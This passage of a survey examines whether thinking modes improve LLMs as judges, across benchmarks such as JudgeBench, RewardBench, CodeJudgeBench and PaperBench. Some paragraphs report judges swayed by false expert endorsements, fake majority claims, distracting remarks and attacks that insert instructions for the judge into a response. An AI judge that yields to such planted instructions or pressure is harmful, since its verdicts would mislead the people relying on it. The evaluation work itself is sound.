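R1 scores far higher than V3 when the answer can be calculated, but barely higher on the preference pairs. The result on the one exception, Emerton-DPO, is unreliable because V3's score there varied from 54% to 70% between tests.

This contrast is weaker support for the view than it looks, because the two halves of the study involve different tasks. Choosing among ten answers to a mathematics question amounts to solving it, since there is no written solution to assess. R1 may lead there only because it is better at mathematics. The preference half also covers more than taste. As their names suggest, Py-DPO concerns Python code and Truthy-DPO concerns truthfulness, so the lack of a gain on them needs some other explanation.

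A test of false authority gives the view better support. Wang, Lou and colleagues attached an expert endorsement to a wrong answer. On mathematics, R1's accuracy fell by 3 points and V3's by 27. On history, R1's fell by 17 and V3's by 18. Reasoning protected R1 when it could work out the answer, but gave almost no protection when the answer depended on recall.

On preferences, however, R1 was less suggestible than V3. When the prompt claimed that most people favoured the wrong response, R1 lost about 21 points on average and V3 about 33. R1 was less affected than V3 on all four collections, although the paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this pressure. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost only 7 points, so the choice of model again mattered more than reasoning did.

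Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. In one example, the researchers added "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", and the judge's reasoning focused on the hike. On Emerton-DPO, attaching a distracting remark to the right response reduced R1's accuracy from 68% to 56%. V3's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 40%, so deliberation may not be the cause. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two responses made both R1 and V3 more likely to choose the later one.

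The study's other matched pair looks worse for reasoning but adds little to the case. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate R1 was about five points less accurate than ordinary Llama on the preference pairs. But the imitator's baseline on psychology was 9% in one test, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 71% in two others, which suggests that something went wrong in producing or reading its answers.

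### How an explanation narrows a verdict

Chain of thought can also hide small differences in quality by making the judge too certain of a single score. Suppose a judge scores two replies from 1 to 9. Before writing any explanation, it gives the first reply a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, for an average of 7.4. It gives the second reply an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8, for an average of 7.2. The averages show a slight preference for the first reply. If the judge writes an explanation first, it may become nearly certain of a 7 for both, and the preference disappears.

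Wang, Zhang and Choi, who found that their four ordinary judges often did better without giving a short explanation, measured this narrowing. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. When GPT-4o named the better response instead of scoring, an explanation reduced the spread of its verdicts from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was almost certain every time. The spread narrowed in every setting they measured for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

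How much an explanation lowers accuracy depends on how the user reads the verdict. When Llama scored responses separately, removing the explanation raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3% if the researchers averaged its possible scores. If they took only the most likely score, which discards the spread of scores anyway, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.2%.

However, narrowing is not specific to taste. Removing the explanation raised Llama's accuracy by 11.7 points on RewardBench's mathematics and code and by 6.8 on Chat, but by only 0.2 on Chat-Hard. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.6 points on Chat-Hard and lowered it by 2.8 on Chat. Even if narrowing harms judges, it doesn't explain why reasoning models gain more on verifiable work.

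The harm may also come partly from weak judges. Most of the models were small, and a small model's brief explanation of a mathematics solution is often wrong. Some small models needed an explanation when choosing the better response. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. None of these judges had training in long reasoning. A user can recover some of the spread by running a judge several times and averaging the scores, because different chains of thought may lead to different verdicts.

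### Predicting where people disagree

If long reasoning makes a judge settle on one answer, the judge should be bad at recognising when people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the HelpSteer2 preference pairs. They asked models to estimate what share of annotators would choose a given label. If 60% chose it and the model estimated 90%, its error was 0.30.

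One study compared R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it with ordinary models built on the same bases, ranging from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models had the smaller error in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely made a significant difference.

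Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which R1 and V3 gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the annotation guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output discussed how people's backgrounds might lead them to differ. The researchers suggest that training on problems with a single right answer may cause the reasoning model to do this.

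Ordinary models did better on the divided items in 70% of comparisons when they wrote out some reasoning first, so deliberation itself doesn't seem to be at fault. On the divided HelpSteer2 pairs, the reasoning models had an average error of 0.240, which was lower than the 0.272 for ordinary models without reasoning but higher than the 0.202 for the same ordinary models with a chain of thought. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the three errors were almost equal, at 0.286, 0.284 and 0.279 in the same order.

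All of these errors are large. The researchers chose items on which the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators, so a model that always answered "half" would have an error of at most 0.167. The test mostly rewards predicting a split, so the reasoning models may have failed because of overconfidence rather than a misunderstanding of what people like.

Predicting the majority's choice is closer to ordinary judging, and the results depended heavily on how the models were asked. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones in 36% of comparisons across all the tasks when Ni and colleagues inferred the majority from a model's estimated percentage, and in 62.5% when they asked for the most likely label and took ten samples. A pairwise judge also has to give one definite answer, and it can pick the right response even if it poorly estimates how many people would disagree.

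## The same model judging with and without thinking

On JudgeBench, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting beat GPT-4o by 24 points, but we can't tell from that comparison how much of the lead came from thinking. OpenAI released o3-mini eight months after GPT-4o, and the two models differ in training and probably in size. The newer model might judge better even without thinking first. To measure the effect of thinking, researchers need to compare two judges that differ in little else.

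### What a matched pair holds fixed

Researchers can have a model with a thinking mode, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, judge the same two responses once with thinking on and once with it off. The weights, and therefore the model's stored knowledge, are the same both times. Apart from small differences in sampling settings, any consistent gap in accuracy must come from what the model writes before its verdict.

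Researchers also compare separate models that share a base and so had the same initial training, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Because their later training differed, a gap in how well they judge could come from R1's longer reasoning or from anything else R1 learned in that training.

Switching thinking off doesn't remove all reasoning, since the prompt may still ask for a short explanation. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) measures how much models still work out before answering in this mode. Any remaining reasoning narrows the gap between the two modes. Comparing the two modes also can't show how a model would have judged without training to reason at length, because both modes use the weights that this training changed.

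Models also differ widely in how much they think when thinking mode is on. Among the five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. If thinking mode makes no difference to a model's judgments, the model may have done very little thinking.

### Switching thinking on and off in Qwen3

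In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three Qwen3 models with and without thinking on pairs from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in model strength can't explain these gains.

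The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. Safety and knowledge improved little, and in some cases got worse. The paper plots the results by category without printing the numbers, so the order of the categories is clearer than the size of the differences.

Two of its examples show how thinking can help or hurt. In a mathematics example, the judge compared two solutions to the problem of counting the factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of these numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. Without thinking, the judge preferred the wrong solution because it was more detailed, but with thinking it did the calculation and noticed that this solution had undercounted the factors of 7 in 49.

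The other pair was about a medical examination, and the judge got it right only without thinking. Even then its reasons were poor, since it judged three of the listed options correct and chose a response partly for being more detailed. With thinking, it settled on the wrong option, a tuning fork of a particular frequency, and rejected the response that disagreed. The judge seems to have lacked the relevant knowledge in both modes, so the extra reasoning had no reliable basis.

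Zhang and colleagues also trained a router, a small network that decides for each pair whether the judge should think. They tested it on another matched pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Using the reasoning model for every pair raised accuracy from 67.3% to 79.9% and took 4.1 times as many tokens as using Llama alone. The router reached 80.9% with 2.9 times as many. It could beat constant thinking only because the reasoning model got some pairs wrong that Llama got right, and the router could partly predict which ones. The Qwen3 judges were much worse at predicting this. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they needed to think, their answer was yes for over 99% of the pairs.

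*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gives exact accuracy figures by category for three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. The researchers showed the models each pair of responses in both orders and treated 50% as the score for guessing. Each cell below gives accuracy without thinking, then with it.

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 / 83.0 | 44.5 / 46.6 | 47.8 / 48.1 | 51.5 / 70.3 |
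| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 60.1 | 71.6 / 71.7 | 65.8 / 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 / 96.1 | 60.1 / 78.8 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 77.1 / 96.1 |

Mathematics and code gain 19 to 21 points at every size, while safety never gains more than 3.5. Saturation can't explain the result for safety, because the two smaller models had plenty of room to improve.

Saturation does seem to matter for Chat. The largest model gains only one point there from thinking, but the smallest gains 19, as much as on mathematics and code. So thinking can help with ordinary requests when the judge is weak enough to misjudge the responses. This doesn't show that thinking helps judges detect fine differences in quality, because Chat doesn't test those well.

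Thinking helps the 4B model almost as much on Chat-Hard as on mathematics and code. This is consistent with the idea that thinking helps mainly with verifiable work, because a judge can check most Chat-Hard responses against the request. Most of the pairs come from LLMBar, where one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often while looking more polished. The smallest model gains little, perhaps because it can't do this check reliably even when it thinks.

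At 4B, thinking corrected about ten verdicts in mathematics and code for every one it spoiled. The ratio was about six to one in Chat-Hard, but only about two to one in Safety and three to two in Chat. (The ratio for mathematics and code is approximate, because the figures behind it imply an accuracy of 81.6% without thinking, not 77.1%.)

The 4B model also thought less when judging safety. Thinking multiplied its computation by 2.45 on mathematics and code, but only by 1.5 on safety. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar difference in their training data, where thinking used 11.2 times as many tokens on general instructions and 3.4 times as many on safety prompts. Part of the difference between domains could therefore reflect how long the judge thinks, although it may also stop early because it has nothing more to work out.

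### Whether examples, rubrics or references do as well

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* also tests four ways to help a judge reach better verdicts with thinking off: showing it seven labelled examples, giving it a rubric, giving it a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and combining three runs. The table gives results for the 4B model, with computation relative to the plain judge in the last column.

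| Setting | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Mathematics and code | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Off, seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Off, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Off, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Off, three runs | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

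Thinking beats every alternative by at least ten points on mathematics and code, but it does worse than examples, rubrics and reference answers on safety. The rubric's lead on safety is even larger for the 1.7B model, which scored 84.5% with a rubric and 71.7% with thinking.

This is probably because thinking and rubrics help in different ways. A rubric defines a good refusal, including rules about hedging and about refusing harmless requests, which the judge can't discover by reasoning longer. In mathematics the rubric adds little, because it's already clear that the right answer should win, and the hard part is working out which answer is right.

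The rubrics may have helped too much, however. The researchers wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench, and in some safety subsets the better response is always a refusal, so a rubric for one of those subsets could reveal which response is labeled better. They also don't report results for thinking and a rubric together, which might have worked better than either alone.

With the reference answer, the thinking judge's lead on mathematics and code fell from 19 points to about 10. The re-solving view predicts a larger drop, but the remaining lead doesn't refute it, because some of Claude's answers may have been wrong and programs are hard to compare with a reference.

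### Four pairs of separate models

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same base or series. They left out closed models because it is unclear how their ordinary and reasoning versions are related. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

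| Pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HelpSteer2 pairs | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 89.7 / 91.2 | 84.2 / 80.5 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 76.5 / 79.0 | 81.3 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct / QwQ-32B | 89.3 / 91.1 | 60.4 / 79.8 | 71.1 / 76.5 | 67.7 / 79.3 | 82.5 / 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct / Thinking | 89.9 / 92.0 | 74.0 / 83.9 | 72.8 / 78.1 | 59.3 / 83.1 | 81.3 / 77.5 |
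| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Instruct / Thinking | 89.0 / 92.9 | 79.5 / 82.4 | 75.9 / 77.9 | 64.6 / 77.6 | 80.0 / 75.0 |

Surprisingly, R1 does worse than V3 on JudgeBench, which tests how well models judge verifiable work, while QwQ-32B beats its non-reasoning counterpart by 19 points.

These scores aren't comparable with those Tan and colleagues reported when they introduced the benchmark, so R1's 80.5% doesn't show an improvement on the 73.1% it scored then. The original test used 350 pairs, but the new one seems to have used 620, the total when the 270 pairs built from Claude's answers are included. Seven of the eight new percentages can't come from a whole number of correct judgments out of 350, while V3's 84.19% and R1's 80.48% match 522 and 499 out of 620. Huang and colleagues also don't mention the both-orders rule, which lowers scores.

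The model versions could also explain V3's lead. DeepSeek has released more than one model under each of the names V3 and R1, and Huang and colleagues don't say which they used. If they compared a later V3 with the first R1, the ordinary model had newer training. Chance is another possible explanation, since the lead is 23 pairs. If the two scores came from separate samples, the 95% margin on their difference would be about 4.2 points, slightly more than the 3.7-point gap.

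Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the knowledge category, which makes up half of the 620 pairs. They suggest that R1 invents facts more often because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning "from zero", without first having it imitate worked examples. That description fits R1-Zero, a separate model, better than R1, so the explanation may be wrong in its details. But a weakness on knowledge agrees with Tan and colleagues' results, in which R1 trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in that category.

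The four JudgeBench results also look less contradictory when ordered by the ordinary model's score. The ordinary models score 60%, 74%, 79% and 84%, and their reasoning counterparts differ from them by +19, +10, +3 and −4 points. All four reasoning models score between 80% and 84%, so the size of the gain depends mostly on how good the ordinary model already was. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a low starting score makes any gain look larger. Still, newer ordinary models seem to have gained much of the ability that once set reasoning judges apart.

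*Multi-Crit* (2025) found something similar in judges that assess responses about images. Thinking helped 8B models on both open-ended and verifiable tasks, especially verifiable ones, but did little for larger models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared recent judges, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at default and low reasoning effort on a classification task. They scored 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On ambiguous items, where they had much more room to improve, they scored 64.2% at default and 64.5% at low. Low effort still allows some thinking, so this result only measures the effect of additional thinking.

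### Preferences and surface features

For the HelpSteer2 test, Huang and colleagues chose pairs in which one response was better overall but the other was better in one respect, such as helpfulness or coherence. They asked each judge first which response was better overall, then which was better in that respect. In all four model pairs, the reasoning model correctly changed its verdict more often. QwQ-32B did so in 91.1% of the cases where its first verdict was right, compared with 83.2% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Reasoning appears to help a judge apply the criterion it is given.

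The table column shows accuracy on the overall question, which is closer to everyday judging. Three reasoning models gain between 2 and 5 points, and R1 loses almost 5. The scores are consistent with a set of 485 pairs. With that many pairs, the margin of error on a difference between two scores is about 5 points, so chance could account for most of these changes.

The labels have another problem. In the one example the paper prints, a user wants a headline for a Facebook advertisement for a house in Seattle. One response scores 0 for both helpfulness and correctness, while the other scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. The first still counts as better overall, apparently because the overall score is the sum of five ratings, which include verbosity and complexity. If Huang and colleagues made the other labels the same way, the test doesn't measure whether judges can recognise the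 response people would prefer.

The BiasBench results are harder to dismiss because all four reasoning models do worse than their partners. BiasBench pairs a good response with a worse one that has a misleadingly attractive feature, such as greater length. It has only 80 pairs, so R1 and QwQ-32B trail their partners by just 13 and 12 pairs, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The other two trail by 3 and 4 pairs, well within the range expected from chance.

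R1 falls behind V3 in only three of the six categories: length, concreteness, and continuation, where the worse response continues the user's text instead of doing what the user asked. V3 got 38 of these 43 pairs right and R1 got 25. On the other 37 pairs, both got 27 right. Huang and colleagues think that reasoning judges go through a list of qualities and give a response too much credit for each one it shows. One would expect this if deliberation doesn't suit matters of taste, since length and specific detail are easy to name. But these pairs were designed to have a better and a worse response, so the failure isn't limited to matters of taste.

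A better procedure can prevent most of a reasoning judge's bias towards surface features. When Huang and colleagues had each judge write a plan before evaluating, R1 rose from 65.0% to 81.3%, level with V3, and QwQ-32B rose from 67.5% to 83.8%, above its partner's 75.0%. With hand-written guidance added to the plan, all four models scored above 93%. Part of the gain may come from an added instruction in the new prompt to ignore length.

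Thinking made judges less biased in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. The researchers took pairs of responses from verifiable categories and had another model lengthen the wrong one. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 83.5% of the time with thinking and 73.9% without. Thinking also made its verdicts more consistent when the researchers reversed the order of the responses or added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. The task differs here as well as the model. When a judge can establish that the longer response is wrong, the length matters less. Wang and colleagues also found reasoning judges more robust on factual content, though still open to bias.

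Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that add instructions for the judge to a response. On average, the reasoning model resisted them better in three of the four pairs, but QwQ-32B did slightly worse than its partner.

### What a judge can derive and what it must recall

Whether work is verifiable or subjective doesn't fully predict whether thinking helps a judge. Thinking helps little on knowledge questions, which have answer keys, but it helped the 4B judge a great deal on Chat-Hard items, which may have none. It may matter more whether the judge can work out what it needs from the text and what it already knows, or must recall a particular fact.

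Tests in which models answer questions themselves offer some support. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking on factual recall. Thinking helped 18 of them and raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The benefit was greatest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest ones, which suggests that thinking can help a model retrieve a fact it has learned but can't supply one it hasn't. Results ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper attributes most of the losses to more frequent refusals when models thought.

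Assigning a standard code to a tumour diagnosis also depends heavily on recall. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), thinking did not improve Qwen3 models' accuracy at this task and often reduced it, although the models got slightly more codes partly right. Thinking also took over 100 times as long, so the researchers tested it on only a tenth of the test data.

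When the answer is in the text, a model may not need to recall anything or derive much. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking raised its accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning and by 0.2 points on reading comprehension. Both scores were already high, so the difference in points is small.

Judging a factual answer differs from producing one, because a candidate response may help the judge recall a fact or may contain a contradiction. A direct test would divide JudgeBench's knowledge category by subject. Its 308 pairs cover 14 subjects, with 22 pairs each if the larger set is as evenly divided as the original. That is too few to compare individual subjects, but mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering together would have 88 pairs, as would history, law, psychology and philosophy. If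 the distinction is right, thinking should help much more in the first group. Sorting each question individually would be better, since some physics questions need only a definition and some legal ones need several steps of inference.

Moral judgments fit neither description well. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports that its five models agreed almost equally in both modes, at 0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, thinking raised agreement from 0.08 to 0.23, though the paper treats this as only suggestive. Greater agreement would not show that the verdicts were better.

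### How many judgments need reasoning

Even if thinking helps a lot with some items, it will barely change a judge's overall accuracy when those items are rare. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated how often judgments need reasoning in PandaLM, a collection of everyday requests with human preference labels. They prompted a language model to rate how much reasoning each judgment required from 1 to 10, and counted ratings of 5 or more as needing reasoning. The requests are grouped by the kind of application they relate to.

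| Category | Items | Share needing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7% |
| Everyday life, such as recipes, shopping and Sudoku | 190 | 24.2% |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5% |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5% |
| Office work | 105 | 6.7% |

By this measure, 141 of the 702 items, or about 20%, needed reasoning. If thinking added 20 points on those items and nothing on the rest, overall accuracy would rise by only four points. In office work it would rise by 1.3 points, too little for a test with 105 items to detect.

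Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason about preferences. They found that its lead over a judge trained only to imitate verdicts was larger in categories with more such items. The lead was about 4.5 points in entertainment and zero in office work. That trend rests on five categories and a trained judge, so it is only indirect evidence about off-the-shelf models.

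The ratings are doubtful. One item asks for a solution to *x*³ − 4*x*² + 6*x* − 24 = 0, and the two responses are *x* = 2 and *x* = 0. The rater gave this judgment a 3 because a judge could easily confirm that *x* = 2 is correct. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the real solution is 4, so both responses are wrong. The rater then gave a 7 to a choice between a repetitive paragraph about American history and a clear list of dates, which most readers could make at a glance. Running one judge several times in each mode on every item would give a better estimate, because the items that need reasoning would be those where thinking reliably corrects a wrong verdict.

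## Judging code without running it

Running unit tests is usually the surest way to find out whether a program works. But many private and older codebases have no adequate tests, and large projects can need a lot of setup before anything runs. A judge that could recognise working code by reading it would avoid the need for tests and setup. However, the ordinary models on JudgeBench were worse at picking working programs than at writing them, even though a model that writes code well seems the obvious choice of judge. Ordinary models also have trouble judging single functions. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight of them on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged whether the code was correct.

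### What a quick reading misses

A judge that can't run a program has to work out what the program should do, choose inputs that might break it, and follow the code line by line on those inputs. Suppose a user asks for the length of the longest run of equal values in a list, and a model writes this:

```python
def longest_run(xs):
    best = 0
    run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == xs[i - 1]:
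            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

On a quick reading, the function looks right. The counter grows while values repeat and resets when they change, and `best` keeps the longest run so far. For [4, 4, 4, 7] it correctly returns 3.

Tracing the function on [7, 4, 4, 4] shows the error. The value changes at the first 4, so `best` becomes 1. The next two 4s raise `run` to 3, but the loop ends and the function returns 1. The function updates `best` only when a value changes, so it never records a run that reaches the end of the list.

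The obvious fix is to return `max(best, run)`. This works for both lists but returns 1 for an empty list, where the answer should surely be 0. The user didn't mention empty lists, so the judge has to infer that requirement.

Even a judge that has written its own version must still find such an input and trace the candidate on it.

### How CodeJudgeBench works

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on 5,352 pairs of solutions. Strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each of 1,055 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench several times. Each pair contains one attempt that passed the unit tests and one that failed, as in JudgeBench.

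In the 2,103 code-generation pairs, the judge chooses between two programs. In the 2,409 code-repair pairs, it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and chooses between two attempts to fix it. In the 840 unit-test pairs, it chooses between two test cases, each with an input and the output expected from a correct program. One of the two outputs is wrong. The judge has no program to read, so it has to work out an output from the problem statement, which is close to solving the problem.

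Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two results, so guessing gives 50%. The general-purpose judges received JudgeBench's prompt, which includes an instruction to write their own answer first. The table gives code-generation scores by difficulty, then overall scores for each task.

| Judge | Kind | Easy | Medium | Hard | Generation | Repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
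| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 72.6 | 61.8 | 43.9 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | 62.3 | 56.5 | 43.4 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Ordinary, trained on code | 76.4 | 62.3 | 41.8 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 |
| Self-Taught-70B | Trained judge | 72.1 | 60.6 | 42.9 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained judge | 72.8 | 63.3 | 45.7 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 |
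| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 93.5 | 78.1 | 47.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Thinking | 99.1 | 89.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking | 98.6 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |

The thinking models lead by a wide margin overall, but the difficulty levels are partly circular. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the best judges got a pair right, so thinking judges were bound to do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones. Their low scores on hard pairs therefore don't show that thinking fails on difficult problems. Ordinary judges also score below 50% on those pairs, which suggests that different judges make the same mistakes.

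Qwen3-8B beats both 70B trained judges by 12 to 14 points on code generation and by about 12 on repair. Thinking probably accounts for much of the lead, since switching it on in other Qwen3 models greatly improved their judging of mathematics and code. It is probably not the only reason, because the trained judges started from Llama 3.1, an older model. Jiang and colleagues did not run any model both with and without thinking, so their comparison does not isolate its effect.

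However, Qwen3-8B barely beats guessing when it judges unit tests. It can apparently judge many programs without being able to work out what a correct one would output. The judge can inspect a program for flaws, but a test case contains only an input and a claimed output. Some inputs may also need more calculation than a small model can do reliably.

### Whether training in coding makes a better judge

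Several of the 14B judges started from the same reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so their scores help show what further training adds. The starting model averages 64.7% over the three tasks. Further training in writing code brought DeepCoder-14B to about o3-mini's level on LiveCodeBench, but it averages only 66.0% as a judge. RM-R1-14B, which was trained to judge, averages 63.1%. At 32B, the RM-R1 judge scores five points lower than the model it started from. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data used to train judges contain too little code.

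AceReason-Nemotron-14B, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on code, reaches 73.9%. It gains almost 14 points on unit tests, where the judge must calculate an output, compared with 9 on code generation and 5 on repair. AceReason-Nemotron and DeepCoder also differ in their data and amount of training, so this doesn't prove that mathematics made the difference. Still, DeepCoder shows that a model can become very good at writing contest programs and remain a mediocre judge of them.

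### Order and style

Reversing the order of the responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second response in all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better when the correct response came first in code generation and second in repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

Removing the comments from programs lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges from 70.3% to 69.3%, and including the writer's full explanation raised it to 71.4%. Comments don't change what a program does, but they can help a judge understand what the writer intended, so these small differences don't necessarily show bias. Accuracy varied much more with the model that wrote the code. QwQ-32B was right on 88% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because Gemini's mistakes are subtler.

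Judges also did worse when they scored each program separately from 1 to 5, mainly because they often gave both the same score. QwQ-32B tied on 47% of the pairs and was right on 86% of the rest. Its accuracy was 69% if each tie counts as half a point, compared with 77% when it chose between the programs directly.

### Dividing correctness into many items

Larger projects are often partly right, whereas a contest program either passes its tests or fails. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers divided the work into 8,316 items, each of which a submission passes or fails. The total score is a weighted average of the items.

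The judge marks each item separately, after reading the paper, the rubric and the ten files it ranks most relevant. To test judges, the researchers marked attempts at five papers by hand and compared the judges' verdicts with their own. The table gives F1 scores for three types of item; random marking scores 0.49 overall. All three reasoning models used high effort.

| Judge | All items | Code development | Execution | Matching results | Cost per paper |
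|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

o3-mini beats GPT-4o by 0.12 on execution and 0.11 on matching results, where the judge can read logs or output files from a completed run. On code development, where it has only the source code and documentation, its lead falls to 0.04. This is much less encouraging than CodeJudgeBench. One possible reason is that a research paper specifies a program less exactly than a contest problem does. The code needed for an item may also be outside the ten files. Starace and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to establish fully that code is correct without running it.

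Dividing the work into many items makes the total less sensitive to random mistakes, but it doesn't remove bias. Suppose a submission deserves to pass 80 of 400 equally weighted items, and the judge is wrong on 17% of both the items that should pass and those that should fail. It will wrongly fail about 14 items and wrongly pass about 54, so the submission will score about 30% instead of 20%. Chance will typically move that score by only about two percentage points. The score is inflated because far more items deserve to fail than to pass. o3-mini was right on 83% of items, so its scores could be inflated in this way, although its mistakes may not be spread evenly.

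Starace and colleagues cut the cost of grading a submission with o3-mini to a tenth by merging the lower levels of the rubric, and the total score stayed close to the original. They tried this on only one submission, and they also saw cases where merging worked badly.

PaperBench gives another example of a model that judges better than it writes. As an agent, o3-mini scored 2.6% on the replication task and GPT-4o scored 4.1%, but o3-mini was clearly the better judge. Its low replication score partly reflects its trouble with tools and its tendency to stop early. A setup that kept it from stopping early raised its score to 8.5%.

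### Patches to whole repositories

A patch is a set of changes to an existing project, and its effects may depend on files it doesn't touch. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework written in Python. Two patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year. One calls `format(year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters, while the other takes the remainder after dividing by 100. For the year 476, both seem to give 76. With an ordinary prompt, the judge treated `format` as Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. But Django's file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

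The judge found this when it had to fill in a template with the effect of each patch, a trace of each test and, if the patches differed, a counterexample. It could search the repository and read the tests, but not run the project's code. On 170 difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took 2.8 times as many steps.

The percentages imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. Of the 18 additional correct verdicts, 15 were on equivalent pairs, so tracing mainly stopped the judge from rejecting harmless differences. With tracing, the judge caught only three more of the 70 real differences. Ugare and Chandra found that the judge often missed differences because it hadn't followed every relevant path through the code. In a separate test, where the judge had a correct patch for comparison, its remaining errors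 included guessing what a library function did from its name.

This experiment fits the step-checking view well, because the model and its knowledge stayed the same while the tracing changed. It also suggests that a capable model may not trace code thoroughly unless the prompt requires it.

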